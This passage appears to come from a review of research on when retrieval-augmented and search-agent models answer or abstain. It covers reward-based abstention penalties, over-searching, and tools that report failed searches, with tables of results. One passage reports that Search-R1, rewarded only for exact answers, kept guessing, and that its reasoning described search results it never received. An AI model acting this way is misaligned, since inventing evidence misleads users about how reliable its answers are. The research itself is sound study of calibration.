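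### A penalty fixed during training

None of these three methods requires the operator to set λ, but each has a built-in preference between answering and abstaining. In Divide-Then-Align, this preference depends on the share of training examples whose preferred response is "I don't know". With no such examples, the model never abstained. As Sun and colleagues raised the share, it abstained more and made steadily less use of both its memory and the retrieved documents.

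In GRACE, the reward sets the preference. Let $q$ be the chance that the documents are sufficient, and $r$ the expected bonus for evidence and answer if they are. Treating the documents as sufficient earns an expected $0.5+q(1+r)$, and declaring them insufficient earns $0.5+(1-q)$. The first is higher when

$$q>\frac{1}{2+r}$$

If the bonus is worth about 1 point, the model should treat the documents as sufficient whenever the chance that they are sufficient is above one-third. The scoring rule gives the same threshold for λ = 0.5, but applies it to the chance that an answer is correct. A one-third threshold would suit a trivia game better than a medical service.

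*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticises methods that train with a fixed penalty for the same reason, that a user who needs more caution can't ask for it after training. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the prompt. The model should answer only when it is confident enough, which they call behavioural calibration, and it doesn't have to report a probability. One model can then be the best at every threshold, whereas different penalties favour different models if the threshold isn't stated.

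It has proved difficult to get a model to follow such an instruction. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put confidence targets in its training prompts, but its developers reported that the model didn't learn to adjust its behavior to them. In Moon's tests of small models, a line about the reply's format changed the abstention rate by 71 points while the stated threshold stayed at 75%. The 2026 paper's method, RLEC, trains the model to adapt its decision to the stated target. For now, an external threshold like the one in selective generation is a simpler way to serve users with different needs.

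### Searching again instead of abstaining

So far, the model has had one set of documents and could only answer or abstain. A search agent, a model that runs its own searches, can also search again if the evidence is poor, but this wastes effort if the answer doesn't exist anywhere.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, first released in January 2026, tested this with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones are about the unknown future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or leave out essential information ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). Nine models from 2024 and 2025 answered the questions without search and with up to ten searches.

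With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The paper also reports these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%.) Much of the drop in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3 3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell by only 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi K2's rate didn't fall at all. For most of these models, search reduced abstention slightly and improved accuracy a lot.

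As the search limit for o4-mini rose from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions improved mostly with the first search and peaked at around seven, while its abstention rate kept falling. Noisy sources made agents search more. With a web collection that excluded Wikipedia, agents used 3.6 times as much computation per correct response, but their average abstention rate barely changed.

A likely reason for the fall in abstention is that few documents indicate that a question has no answer. The researchers had a language model sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Models abstained on 89–99% of the questions for which search returned only documents indicating no answer, and on 16–20% of those for which it returned only documents that seemed to support one. Documents indicating no answer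 made up just 13–22% of the total, so an agent that responds to an empty search by searching harder will rarely find evidence that it should stop.

Changing the prompt made models abstain correctly more often, with little loss of accuracy. Telling six of the models that abstaining was acceptable raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%. Adding documents that explained why the questions had no answer raised correct abstention only to 53.8%, perhaps because the retriever seldom ranked those documents highly.

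### A search tool that reports its own failures

Ordinary search tools return their best passages even if all of them are useless, so a failed search looks to the agent like a successful one. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested a tool that reports the failure instead. They ran each of 557 questions twice, once with a full index of Wikipedia and once with the articles containing the answer deleted. In the second run, a perfect detector replaced the passages with a message that the tool had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

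The table gives the share of questions on which each agent abstained after the deletion, averaged over two datasets. "Prompt rule" means the tool worked normally, but the agent's instructions were to answer "unknown" if it had no supporting evidence. In the last column, the tool's message included an extra sentence suggesting another query or the answer "unknown".

| | Ordinary tool | Prompt rule | Refusal message | Refusal message with suggestion |
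|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% | 5% |

For the first three agents, a single sentence from the tool worked far better than a rule in the prompt, and their wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5% on average. However, this required the tool to withhold the passages. When it returned them with a low-confidence warning, these agents abstained on 29.2% of the questions, compared with 24.4% with no warning.

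Search-R1 kept answering for a different reason from the Claude models. Its developers trained this 7-billion-parameter model to search by rewarding answers that exactly matched the correct one. Answering "Unknown" never earned a reward, so λ was effectively 0 and a guess could raise the reward but never lower it. In 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning described search results it had never received.

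Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory. After the refusal message, Opus answered about 45% of the questions correctly and about 47% incorrectly. Under the scoring rule, answering these questions beats abstaining on all of them if λ is below about 0.96. The true threshold is probably higher because the automatic grading missed some correct answers. Under strict grounding, all of these answers are failures. Under the policy that Divide-Then-Align and ERA aim for, the model should give the answers that come from reliable memory, and only the other half are failures.

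The prompt rule worked poorly for Opus. It reduced correct answers from memory by about 16 points and wrong answers by about 4, so on these questions it would help only for λ above about 4. With Sonnet, it reduced correct answers by 3 points and wrong ones by 6, so it would help for λ above about 0.5. The same instruction can thus lead two models from the same company to withhold quite different mixes of correct and wrong answers.

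A real tool doesn't know when its index lacks the answer, so Chandradevan and colleagues also tried imperfect detectors. The first judges a search by the pattern of its relevance scores. The second uses a reranker, a model that reads the question and passage together, with a threshold set to refuse on about 10% of answerable questions. The third is a language model that removes passages that don't support an answer and refuses if none are left. For Qwen3 8B, with Natural Questions first and HotpotQA second, in percent:

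| Detector | Refused at least once, unanswerable | Refused at least once, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Accuracy, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 15.2 / 12.3 | 31.5 / 28.0 |
| Relevance scores | 16.0 / 37.0 | 5.4 / 7.0 | 25.7 / 25.7 | 31.1 / 28.3 |
| Reranker | 46.3 / 61.0 | 8.2 / 11.3 | 45.1 / 45.0 | 30.7 / 29.7 |
| Language model | 61.1 / 71.0 | 28.4 / 34.3 | 53.7 / 57.0 | 30.4 / 27.0 |
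| Perfect | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 90.7 / 97.3 | 31.5 / 28.0 |

The more failures a detector caught, the more often the agent abstained, so the detector is the weak point for an agent that acts on refusals. All of these detectors check for missing evidence, so they would probably classify a search that returns only the Murakami article as a success.

False refusals lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy only slightly, partly because it answered fewer than a third of the answerable questions correctly even without them. More capable agents lost more accuracy. With the language-model detector, Haiku 4.5 received at least one refusal on 51.7% of the answerable HotpotQA questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 54.0% to 45.3%. Qwen3 32B's accuracy on the same questions fell from 32.0% to 24.0%.
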